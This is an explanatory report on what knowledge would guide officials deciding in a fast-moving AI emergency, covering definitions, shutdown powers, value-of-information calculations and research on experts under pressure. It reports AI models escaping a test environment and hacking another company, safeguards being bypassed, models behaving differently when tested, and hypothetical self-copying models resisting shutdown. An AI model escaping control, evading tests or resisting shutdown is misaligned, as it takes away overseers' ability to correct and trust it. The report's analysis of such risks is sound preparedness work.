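# What knowledge would guide decisions in a fast-moving AI emergency

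## What an AI emergency is and who has to decide

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and decisions cannot wait for a full investigation. A minister, a security adviser or the head of an AI company would have to act within hours or days, before anyone had explained what was happening. Researchers know a good deal about how AI systems fail, and lawyers and policy institutes have written many plans for governing them, but most of this work was not meant to guide decisions in an emergency. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, observes that research on keeping AI systems under control is extensive, but very little of it covers what to do once control is lost.

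### Crises and AI emergencies

*The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) explains each feature of the standard definition of a crisis in crisis management research, which dates from 1989. In a crisis, policymakers face a serious threat to the basic structures or values of a system and must make vital decisions under time pressure and great uncertainty. A threat can be serious even if it kills few people. The anthrax letters of 2001 caused few deaths, but the fear they spread helped to paralyse parts of the United States for weeks. Climate change and pension deficits are serious too, but they lack the urgency of a crisis. The uncertainty covers the cause, the likely damage and the effect of any remedy.

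Uncertainty does most harm when the people in charge don't notice it. Boin and 't Hart retell the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Operators misread a warning signal and applied the correct procedure for the problem they thought they had, which made the real problem worse. They could not see why it persisted, so they applied the same kind of remedy again, and someone found the true fault just in time.

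An ordinary software failure rarely reaches this point, because engineers can usually find the faulty change and reverse it. A cyberattack can be a full crisis, but the rules for handling one fit AI badly. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that Australia defines a cyber incident as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, because nobody has broken in and the system is running normally. Officials who treated the event as a cyber incident would call in the wrong people.

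*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the definition in a Californian law, Senate Bill 53. Such a threshold is useful to legislators but less useful on the first day of an emergency, when officials would have to forecast the deaths and damage before they have the evidence to do so.

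### Misuse, loss of control and cascading failure

In a misuse emergency, people use an AI system to do harm. In September 2025, for example, the US developer Anthropic determined that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to infiltrate technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is hard or impossible. An example would be a model that copies itself onto rented computers and resists shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. But the report covers evidence published before December 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging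 Face. Whether such an escape counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The report's definition requires that there is no clear path to regaining control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with potentially catastrophic results. A model that its maker can still switch off fits the RAND definition more easily. The difference matters because an emergency plan needs triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that start its steps. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

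A cascading failure can happen without an attacker or a runaway model. If thousands of firms rely on the same AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, a hidden flaw could make it fail everywhere on the same morning, stopping payments and then the deliveries that depend on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) warns that even limited incidents can spread in this way across connected systems and make governments more likely to misread each other's intentions.

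Each type of emergency calls for a different first response. A developer can close the accounts of people who misuse its model. Stopping an escaped model may require cutting off its computing power, which means reaching whoever owns the machines. When a widely used system fails, responders need to restore an older version and keep hospitals and banks working in the meantime. A response that suits one type can be harmful in another. For example, shutting down a model that essential services depend on could itself start a cascade of failures.

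### Frontier and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. If the developer runs the model on computers it controls and customers use it over the internet, the developer can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, so the developer cannot recall it. Users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it, which makes misuse harder for investigators to trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of risk after such a release as international and irreversible.

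Whether a model's weights are open or closed determines whether a shutdown order can work at all. A closed model whose weights have been stolen is as hard to recall as an open one. Knowing that a model is open-weight is also not enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that among the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on the sharing platform Hugging Face, some are about 400 times larger than others, with very different capabilities.

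The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) concludes from this that before a government restricts a closed American model, someone should show that open-weight and foreign models don't already have the dangerous capability. If they already have it, the restriction adds no security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch or switch off. The reasoning is sound, but testers would have to try the same task on a range of other models, which is reasonable over a week but may be impossible in an afternoon.

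### Who decides and what each can see

The developer has the most information, because its staff hold the usage logs, internal test results and unreleased models. According to Somani and colleagues, detecting a loss of control depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. But even the developer's information is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in testing may not carry over. It adds that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves.

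Cloud companies and data-centre operators can see which customers are using large amounts of computing power and can cut them off, though they may not know what the computing is for. Operators of banks, hospitals and power grids see the damage, possibly before anyone connects it to an AI system. Governments have weak ties to some of these companies and operators. The Strategist says that most of the companies and experts Australia would need are unfamiliar with its emergency arrangements. In the United States, according to The Future Society, a policy organisation, no agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

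Government safety institutes have technical staff and some access to models. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to the British Parliament in October, AI minister Narayan (2026) reported that the country's AI Security Institute had more than 100 specialists and was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan also described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to retain access to models before release, which suggests that this access is not guaranteed. The institute's tests show what a model can do, but not what a particular copy of it is doing during an emergency. At the time of the statement, Britain was still developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

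National security officials can add intelligence about hostile states and criminal groups, which helps with attribution, or finding out who or what caused an attack or failure. In the United States they may also see the results of classified tests, under a presidential order that, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, sets up a voluntary process. Other officials join depending on the sector at risk. On 7 April 2026, for example, the US Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve held an urgent meeting with bank chiefs. The Small Wars Journal account links the meeting to the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Heads of government have the least first-hand information and rely on what the others report. They settle disagreements and authorise steps that nobody below them may take.

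Developers hold much of the technical knowledge, while the state holds much of the legal authority. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that lawmakers lack any meaningful insight into what the models can do (ARI, 2026). The groups were lobbying for binding standards, and their letter overstates the problem, since government testers do see some models before release. But its main point still holds, because testers' findings do not automatically reach the people who must decide.

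A confrontation in June 2026 shows this division in practice. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's own tests indicated that less capable models could reproduce the results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government had little chance to check it in 90 minutes. The department withdrew the controls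 almost 20 days later.

The legal basis for such orders is unsettled. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when or by what standard to use it. A Lawfare contributor looked for a statute that would let the president force developers to submit models for vetting. The contributor rejected two because using them this way would stretch the law, and thought a third, the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, was unlikely to provide a stable basis. A separate Lawfare analysis noted that the act's powers were meant for steel mills and tank factories and are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI safeguards.

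Several proposals would give officials clearer authority. One bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusal (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). California's governor recommended a similar state power on 18 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). A day later, three members of Congress published an outline that includes authority to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such phrases are standards of judgement, so whoever holds the power would still have to decide under pressure what evidence meets them. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*,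 written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) worries instead that fear of AI may make emergency powers routine before any emergency has occurred.

### The response and the rules made afterwards

Officials face two kinds of decision, and each requires different knowledge. The immediate response, which takes hours to weeks, involves deciding whether to shut a model down, whom to warn and which services to protect. These decisions depend on current facts about the system involved. Making rules afterwards takes weeks to months. Legislators must decide what the law should require of every developer, so they need to know why the event happened and whether it is likely to recur.

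In practice the two overlap. The "kill switch" bill appeared within days of the Hugging Face break-in becoming public, long before a full inquiry could have finished. The June order was a response, but to have the controls lifted, Anthropic had to commit to working with the government on protocols for future releases. An agreement made in an emergency therefore became something close to a standing rule.

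Governments can also act too quickly when making rules. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, recommends drafting treaties and agreements in advance so that leaders don't have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. It says the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because the regulatory agencies and legal frameworks already existed.

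### Two views on preparation

One approach is to write detailed plans for the most likely crises. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked through three scenarios for the US government. In the first, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. In the second, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper assesses how the government would detect each crisis, what it could do and where it would fall short. It recommends a formal plan for each scenario, with triggers, regular drills and a standing emergency unit.

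The argument is that people who plan for terrorism and pandemics already prepare for threats whose form and timing they cannot know. A scenario can also be useful without coming true. In the loss-of-control scenario, worried employees might have warned the government but do not know whom to contact, and that gap would matter in many other emergencies. The Strategist adds that people need to know before a crisis who may authorise pausing a service or isolating a system. A playbook is a plan that sets out who does what, and in which order, when a given kind of event occurs.

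The other school expects the guess to be wrong. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to act competently later. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
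- A technology with large military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
- The necessary institutions take years to build.

If all four hold, waiting for clarity means starting too late, but detailed rules written now would rely on a forecast that could be wrong. Winter and Bullock think governments forecast technology badly. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress regulated home taping shortly before the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete. They add that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Rules based on a poor forecast are also hard to undo.

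Winter and Bullock would therefore spend on measures that help in many futures. They list reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, channels for sharing information with allies, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, government testing of models and better security for model weights. "Radical" refers to the scale of the effort. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such a large transition justifies the cost of a measure, even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted.

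That calculation depends on the claim that the measures have few drawbacks besides their expense, but flexible legal authority also carries the danger Frazier describes, which is not financial. The essay is also mainly about regulation over years. In an emergency that unfolds over hours, a government with excellent testers and well-drafted powers may still not know who should call whom. A playbook can specify this, but it can also lead people to follow a procedure meant for a different problem, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

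The two schools partly agree. Wasil and colleagues also want government auditors inside the companies and regular interviews with developers' staff, which would help in almost any scenario, and Winter and Bullock accept that some anticipation is necessary. They disagree about how closely a real emergency is likely to resemble a scenario written in advance, and so about how much limited time and attention should go into writing scenarios.

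## How a deadline changes what a fact is worth

Whether governments write detailed playbooks or build general capacity, officials will have to choose a response with only some of the facts. They can use decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, to work out which facts would improve that choice and how long to wait for them.

### Choosing without all the facts

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described what the standard theory of rational choice requires of the person choosing. The chooser must know what each action could lead to, rank all the outcomes consistently and, in one common version, attach a probability to each. The theory does not allow for unanticipated consequences. Simon saw no evidence that people do these calculations, or could do them, in choices of any complexity.

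Simon suggested that people look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer above it, without waiting to see what the next buyer would pay. This saves a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal sequences. By looking only for a clearly winning position, he cut the number he examined to fewer than 100 in each of two games he tried.

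Bounded rationality is Simon's name for choice within limits of knowledge and calculation. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon distinguished two ways to satisfice: find the best answer for a simplified world, or a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. Neither is better in general. His evidence came mainly from companies and public agencies doing ordinary work, so it is more useful for understanding human limits than for deciding what to do in a crisis. One weakness of satisficing is that people lower their standards when good options are hard to find, so a crisis team might accept a response it would have rejected hours earlier.

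### What attribution is worth

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if decision-makers learn a fact before they choose. The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If p(c) is the probability of cause c, and L(a, c) is the loss from taking action a when the cause is c, then learning the cause for certain is worth

V = min_a [Σ_c p(c) L(a, c)] − Σ_c p(c) [min_a L(a, c)]

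V is how much knowing the cause lowers officials' average loss, because they can pick the best action for that cause instead of one action for all the possible causes.

The following example and its numbers are invented. An attack has damaged a country's power grid. The government suspects a hostile state, but terrorists or an AI system outside anyone's control could also be responsible. The government can confront the state, cooperate with it against the attacker, or only isolate and harden its own systems.

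| Response | Hostile state (0.5) | Terrorists (0.2) | AI outside control (0.3) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the state | 20 | 70 | 100 | 54 |
| Cooperate with the state | 80 | 30 | 20 | 52 |
| Only isolate and harden systems | 50 | 40 | 50 | 48 |

Confronting the state, for instance, has an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 54. Without more information, the government should isolate its systems, which has the lowest expected loss, 48. If it knew the cause, it would confront the state if guilty and cooperate in the other two cases, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 22. Attribution, which officials also ask for in exercises, is therefore worth 48 − 22 = 26.

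But an investigation takes time. If the damage grows by 4 for each day the government waits, waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if it arrives within 6.5 days. If it will take longer, the government does better to isolate its systems at once.

### Five conditions for a usable fact

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never raises the expected loss, since people who learn something useless can still act as they had planned. The theorem assumes that gathering the information does not change the situation. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a man guarding a match who is sure it is dry because he has already lit it. The theorem also assumes that the people choosing will draw the right conclusion from what they learn and act on it.

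An emergency can make all of these assumptions false. Gathering information takes time, probing a hacked computer may alert the attacker, and tired officials may misjudge a finding. A fact is usable in an emergency only if it helps officials choose among the available options, arrives before the deadline, is short enough to pass on correctly, comes from a source they trust, and would do limited damage if it were wrong.

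A fact has to help officials choose between options because, by Good's theorem, information is worth nothing if every possible answer leads to the same action. In the example, a yes or no to "Was it the state?" is worth the full 26. Once officials know that the state is innocent, they will cooperate with it, whether the attacker is a terrorist group or an AI. An answer to "Was it terrorists?" alone is worth only 2. Similarly, an explanation of how a model's training made it dangerous could be true and important but worth nothing during the emergency if officials would disconnect the same machines anyway. Months later, it could be worth a great deal to the people writing the law.

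Planners can find the facts that would help them choose between options by starting from the decision. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes a simplified study of Boston's water supply that did this. The researchers first asked which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the chance of meeting demand in a given year below 95%. This divided the possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists only had to judge how likely each category was, rather than forecast the climate in detail. The method loses detail, since "too dry" covers both a slight shortage and a disaster.

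The deadline matters because a late fact cannot affect the choice, and because facts go out of date. In *Economics of Information Systems*, the economist Jacob Marschak (1969) complained that statistical theory ignored both kinds of delay. He also showed that speed can be worth more or less than precision. Suppose that analysts can report tomorrow whether the state is guilty, with a one-in-five chance of being wrong, or give a certain answer in six days. Acting on the early report gives an expected loss of 34.4, plus 4 for the day's wait, for a total of 38.4. Waiting for the certain answer gives an expected loss of 22, plus 24 for the six days, for a total of 46, so the early report is better.

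Newer information is not always more useful, though. In Marschak's example, someone in a Catholic country chooses a restaurant for Sunday. Last Sunday's menu is a better guide than Friday's, although it is five days older. Officials could likewise learn more from an old incident that closely resembles the present one than from this morning's news about a different system.

Brevity matters because of what Marschak calls garbling. A message that might change on its way to the decision-maker can't become more valuable and will usually become less so. Suppose investigators are certain whether the state is guilty, but their finding passes through three people, each with a one-in-ten chance of reversing it. The finding is about 76% reliable when it reaches the minister, and its value has fallen from 26 to about 11. A short message is easier to repeat correctly. Marschak accepts that sending a full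 set of probabilities may cost too much, and says the choice of summary should depend on what it contributes to the decision. "Probably the state, four chances in five" would be enough here, while a forty-page forensic report might not reach the minister intact.

Trust matters because officials act on how reliable they believe a source to be. The report with a one-in-five chance of error is worth 13.6 to officials who judge its reliability correctly. If they believe it is right less than about 58% of the time, they will isolate their systems whatever its findings, and it is worth nothing to them. Too much trust can be worse, because officials who treat a report that is right only 55% of the time as certain face an expected loss of 49.9, compared with 48 if they had no report. In the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, the company's own test results were relevant but hard for officials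 to trust. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that expert advice based on predictions can often undermine trust when both the experts and the people they advise are sure to be surprised.

The damage from a wrong fact depends on what officials do because of it. If a false report leads them to confront an innocent state, the expected loss is 88, compared with 46 for isolating their systems. If a false report clears a guilty state and they cooperate with it, they lose 80 instead of 50. In theory the value of information already includes such errors, so this condition would be redundant if officials knew exactly how reliable each report was. On the first day they usually won't, so it makes sense to ask how bad a mistake would be. Mistakenly taking a data centre offline for a day is much easier to correct than publicly accusing a nuclear-armed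 state. Alarms and triggers raise the same problem because they can go off when nothing is wrong.

### Buying time

A holding action is a temporary step that limits the damage and leaves the other options open. If the government isolates its most exposed systems first, and this reduces the loss for each day of waiting from 4 to 1, it can justify waiting up to 26 days for attribution. The certain answer also becomes the better choice of the two reports, with a total loss of 28 compared with 35.4 for the early, less reliable one. A holding action that causes little loss itself can therefore make a slow, careful investigation worthwhile when it would otherwise have come too late.

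Environmental economists reached a similar result for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that this value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, at least when the choice is between full development and none. So a government that holds its position benefits from the extra time only if somebody uses it to find something out.

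Holding actions can also cause greater losses than in the example. If isolating the systems caused a one-off loss of 10, the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 26 days to 16. If the answer were due within three days, the government would do better to wait without isolating anything. If hospitals depend on the systems, isolation could cause more harm than the attack.

### Where the calculation breaks down

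The example assigns a probability to every cause and a numerical value to every outcome. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) describes situations of deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different events are or how to value the outcomes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) places AI regulation in this category. In an AI emergency, decision-makers also face a deadline.

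Small disagreements about probability can change which choice is best. Suppose advisers differ only on the probability that the state is guilty, and agree that an AI is one and a half times as likely a culprit as terrorists. Isolating systems is then the best choice only if the probability of the state's guilt is between about 42% and 58%. An adviser who puts it at 40% should recommend cooperation, and one who puts it at 60% should recommend confrontation. Confident officials also see less reason to investigate. One who is 90% sure of the state's guilt would value attribution at only 6.4 and wait less than two days for it, even if that confidence is misplaced.

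Robust choice addresses this problem by looking for an action that does reasonably well across many possible futures, rather than the best action for one forecast. Isolating systems is not the best response to any of the three causes, but it loses at most 50, while cooperating can lose 80 and confronting can lose 100. If the state is guilty, however, a government that isolates its systems loses 50, when confronting the state would have lost only 20.

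*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts look for robust plans by running a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to see which ones make a plan fail. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The researchers varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money depended mostly on two of them, the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay to uninsured owners. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would be costly because they assumed Congress would pay these owners nothing. Almost any other assumption would have reversed their conclusion.

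The same researchers tested a California water agency's 25-year plan in 200 possible futures. The plan exceeded its cost goal in nearly 120. When they kept its early steps but added a review every five years, with corrections if supply fell too far behind demand, that number dropped to about 30.

These are the researchers' accounts of their own method, and neither case shows that the robust plan did better in practice. The work also took computer models and, for the water agency, workshops with managers and residents, which nobody could organise in an afternoon. For an AI emergency, planners could use the method in advance to find the two or three assumptions on which the choice between confronting, cooperating and isolating depends, so that officials would know what to ask when the emergency came.

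The losses in the table are harder to defend than the probabilities because they are political judgements. If the economy minister thinks every figure for isolating systems should be five points higher, cooperation becomes the best choice, and no discovery about the attacker will settle whether the minister is right. Simon met a similar dispute in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two agencies jointly ran the city's playgrounds. Their heads seemed to agree on the aims but kept fighting over money. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator as a place for children to play with adult guidance. In a later study, Simon and a colleague gave executives the same description of a company's troubles. Sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while manufacturing executives identified a problem of internal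 organisation. Defence and technology ministers could disagree about an AI attack in a similar way.

The table may also be incomplete. Helgeson points out that the usual methods of decision theory begin only after someone has listed the actions and the possible states of the world. The table's three causes don't include, for example, a faulty software update that looked like an attack. People seem to sense this limitation. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they could not calculate. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the options he had given them, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. Isolating systems first and deciding later is an option of this kind that the table omits. If the answer comes in five days, its expected loss is 27, against 48 for the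 best of the original three. Officials with an hour to spare might therefore gain more by looking for a fourth option than by arguing about who was responsible.

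## Studies of experts under pressure, checklists and simple rules

People who handle emergencies for a living mostly act without comparing options, although decision theory treats a choice as a comparison. Psychologists have studied how these people choose, when their instincts can be trusted, and whether a checklist or a short rule improves the result.

### How fire commanders decide

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a study funded by the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters about 32 difficult incidents, nearly all of them fires. The firefighters averaged 23 years of experience, none had less than 12, and most had been in command at the incidents they described. The interviewers then went back over each incident in order and identified 156 decision points, or moments when the commander could have done something else.

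At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew what to do. Commanders had to invent a response at 11 points and weighed options against each other at only 18. The researchers had expected them to save time by comparing only two options, but even that was rare. Commanders made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and they rarely felt that they had made a decision.

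Klein and colleagues call this a recognition-primed decision, in which a person matches a situation to a familiar type and mentally checks one response, without comparing options. The commander notices cues at the scene, such as the colour of the smoke or the sponginess of a roof, and matches them to a type of fire known from many earlier ones. Recognising the type gives the commander a goal, a usual response and some expectations about what will happen next. The commander gives the order if the match is good, but if something doesn't fit, imagines carrying out the response and changes or drops it if it would go wrong. The commander considers another response only after dropping the first.

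One commander arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The standard harness fastens from the front, but she was face down. The commander imagined turning her over, realised that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected the idea. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and the commander could think of no other way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which buckles from behind. The commander settled on it in less than a minute. The belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the commander realised that an ordinary rope would have worked, but had not thought of it at the time.

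The expectations matter as much as the response. In another case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did little, and the house became very hot and very quiet. The officer did not know what was happening but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the source of the fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the officer noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's small effect did not fit the usual pattern.

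The study explains how commanders choose, but it is a poor guide to how well they choose, because the researchers did not score the decisions. They relied on the commanders' memories, and eleven of the incidents were more than three years old. They also did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision alike. When commanders could not think of an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one and counted the moment as a decision point, which probably raised the share of decisions made without comparison. But according to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), other researchers later found the same general pattern in military command and in the management of offshore oil installations.

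One fire in the study was much more like a first AI emergency than the others. In midwinter a tank ruptured at a station that pumped oil and gas to the Midwest, and the oil burned in a wall of flame over 50 feet high. Fire companies came from six small towns. The site had no water and hardly any foam, and at first nobody was clearly in command. The chiefs had never seen anything like it, and one of them said "our heads were like stone". They had to compare options or invent a response at 12 of 22 decision points, while commanders in all the other incidents had to do so at 17 of 134. The chiefs made little progress for two days and spent the third only planning. Containing the fire took a week, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see immediately what to do. There may be no consultants with comparable experience in a first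 AI emergency.

### What people do as time runs out

People who don't recognise the situation have to compare their options. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied how a deadline changes this comparison, first in a computer simulation and then with students.

In the simulation, the researchers tried ten methods of choosing on thousands of random problems. The most thorough method scores every option on every attribute and gives more weight to the important attributes. Its accuracy without a time limit is defined as 1, and choosing at random scores 0. When the researchers allowed only 50 mental operations, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, the thorough method's accuracy fell to about 0.2 in one setting, because it ran out of time before it reached some options. A rougher method, elimination by aspects, starts with the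 most important attribute, drops every option that falls short on it, and moves on to the next. Its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the best of the ten in three of the four settings. With very little time, then, it is better to learn one important thing about every option than everything about a few. In the invented attack on a power grid, officials with only minutes could refuse any response that might lose more than 60, which leaves only isolating the systems.

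In the first experiment with people, 16 students each made 40 choices among four gambles, with real money at stake. They had to open boxes on a screen to see the odds and prizes, so the computer could record what they looked at. Half of the problems had no time limit, and the other half had a limit of 15 seconds. Under the limit, students opened about 17 boxes instead of 35 and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They also spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome, and moved somewhat from studying one gamble at a time towards comparing all four on a single outcome. In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They also sped up, but filtered the information only slightly and kept the same method of choosing.

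Payne and colleagues suggest that people first hurry, then ignore the less important information, and change their method only under severe pressure. The evidence for this order is weak because it comes from comparing two small groups, and on the main measure the change of method at 15 seconds narrowly missed statistical significance.

Practice had a clearer effect. The 15-second limit made choices worse mainly in the first 20 problems. In the last 20, students did about as well with the limit as without it. Officials facing their first AI emergency would be like the students at the start of the session, unless they had practised.

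A fixed deadline is also only one kind of time pressure. *When time is money* describes two later experiments in which delay itself had a cost. Under this pressure, people did worse when the aim was to choose accurately than when it was to save effort. Telling a crisis team to be thorough while the damage grows could similarly backfire.

### How a threat narrows a group's attention

In 1981, the management researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed the threat-rigidity thesis, which holds that threats make people, groups and organisations rigid, even without a deadline. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, people under threat take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people at the top. Both changes push them towards the response they know best.

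A group's reaction also depends on where it thinks the threat comes from. If the group blames an outsider and expects to win, it unites behind its leaders and plays down dissent. If it blames itself or expects to lose, leaders lose support and members disagree openly. An AI emergency could produce both reactions at once. Ministers who suspect a hostile state might stop listening to doubters, while the company whose model escaped might be too divided to tell the ministers clearly what happened.

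Staw and colleagues thought that rigidity, or sticking to a familiar response, may be right when a situation is close to earlier ones. It becomes dangerous when circumstances have changed so much that the old lessons no longer apply. A security team's familiar response is to search for an intruder. That is right if a person has broken in, but if an AI system is acting on its own, the team could lose hours looking for someone who doesn't exist.

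This warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Staw and colleagues reviewed existing research rather than collecting new data, and much of the research on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of later work and concluded that researchers had often strayed from the theory's assumptions. They also called for research into which kinds of threat produce rigidity and under what conditions.

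To guard against this, *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a conference paper about large and unfamiliar emergencies, recommends crew resource management, the training that teaches airline crews to speak up and captains to listen. Klein suggests another safeguard, the premortem, which takes only a few minutes. Before a team carries out a plan, its members imagine that the plan has already failed disastrously. Each spends two minutes writing down why, and then everyone reads out their reasons, starting with the leader. The exercise gives people permission to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Kahneman and Klein both recommend it, though they don't report a test of whether it improves decisions.

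### When to trust an expert's instinct

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the officer school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt certain when making them. Klein had learned the opposite lesson from his experience with fire commanders. The two expected to disagree, but after working together for several years, they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition.

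They set two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to give reliable cues about what is happening or what will happen next, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. People who forecast political events decades ahead meet neither. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but do better over time because the cues they have learned are real.

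People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so he infected them.

Experts' own confidence is little help in judging whether they meet the conditions, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one. Many professionals are also good at one part of their job and bad at another, without knowing which is which. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether experience had produced real expertise. He found that it had for test pilots and accountants, but not for stockbrokers or intelligence analysts. The finding about intelligence analysts matters because governments would turn to them for attribution.

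A first AI emergency as a whole meets neither condition. Nobody has been through one, and developers keep replacing AI systems with new ones that may behave differently. AI researchers have long experience watching models in tests, but models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the researchers may have learned a false lesson, as the typhoid doctor did.

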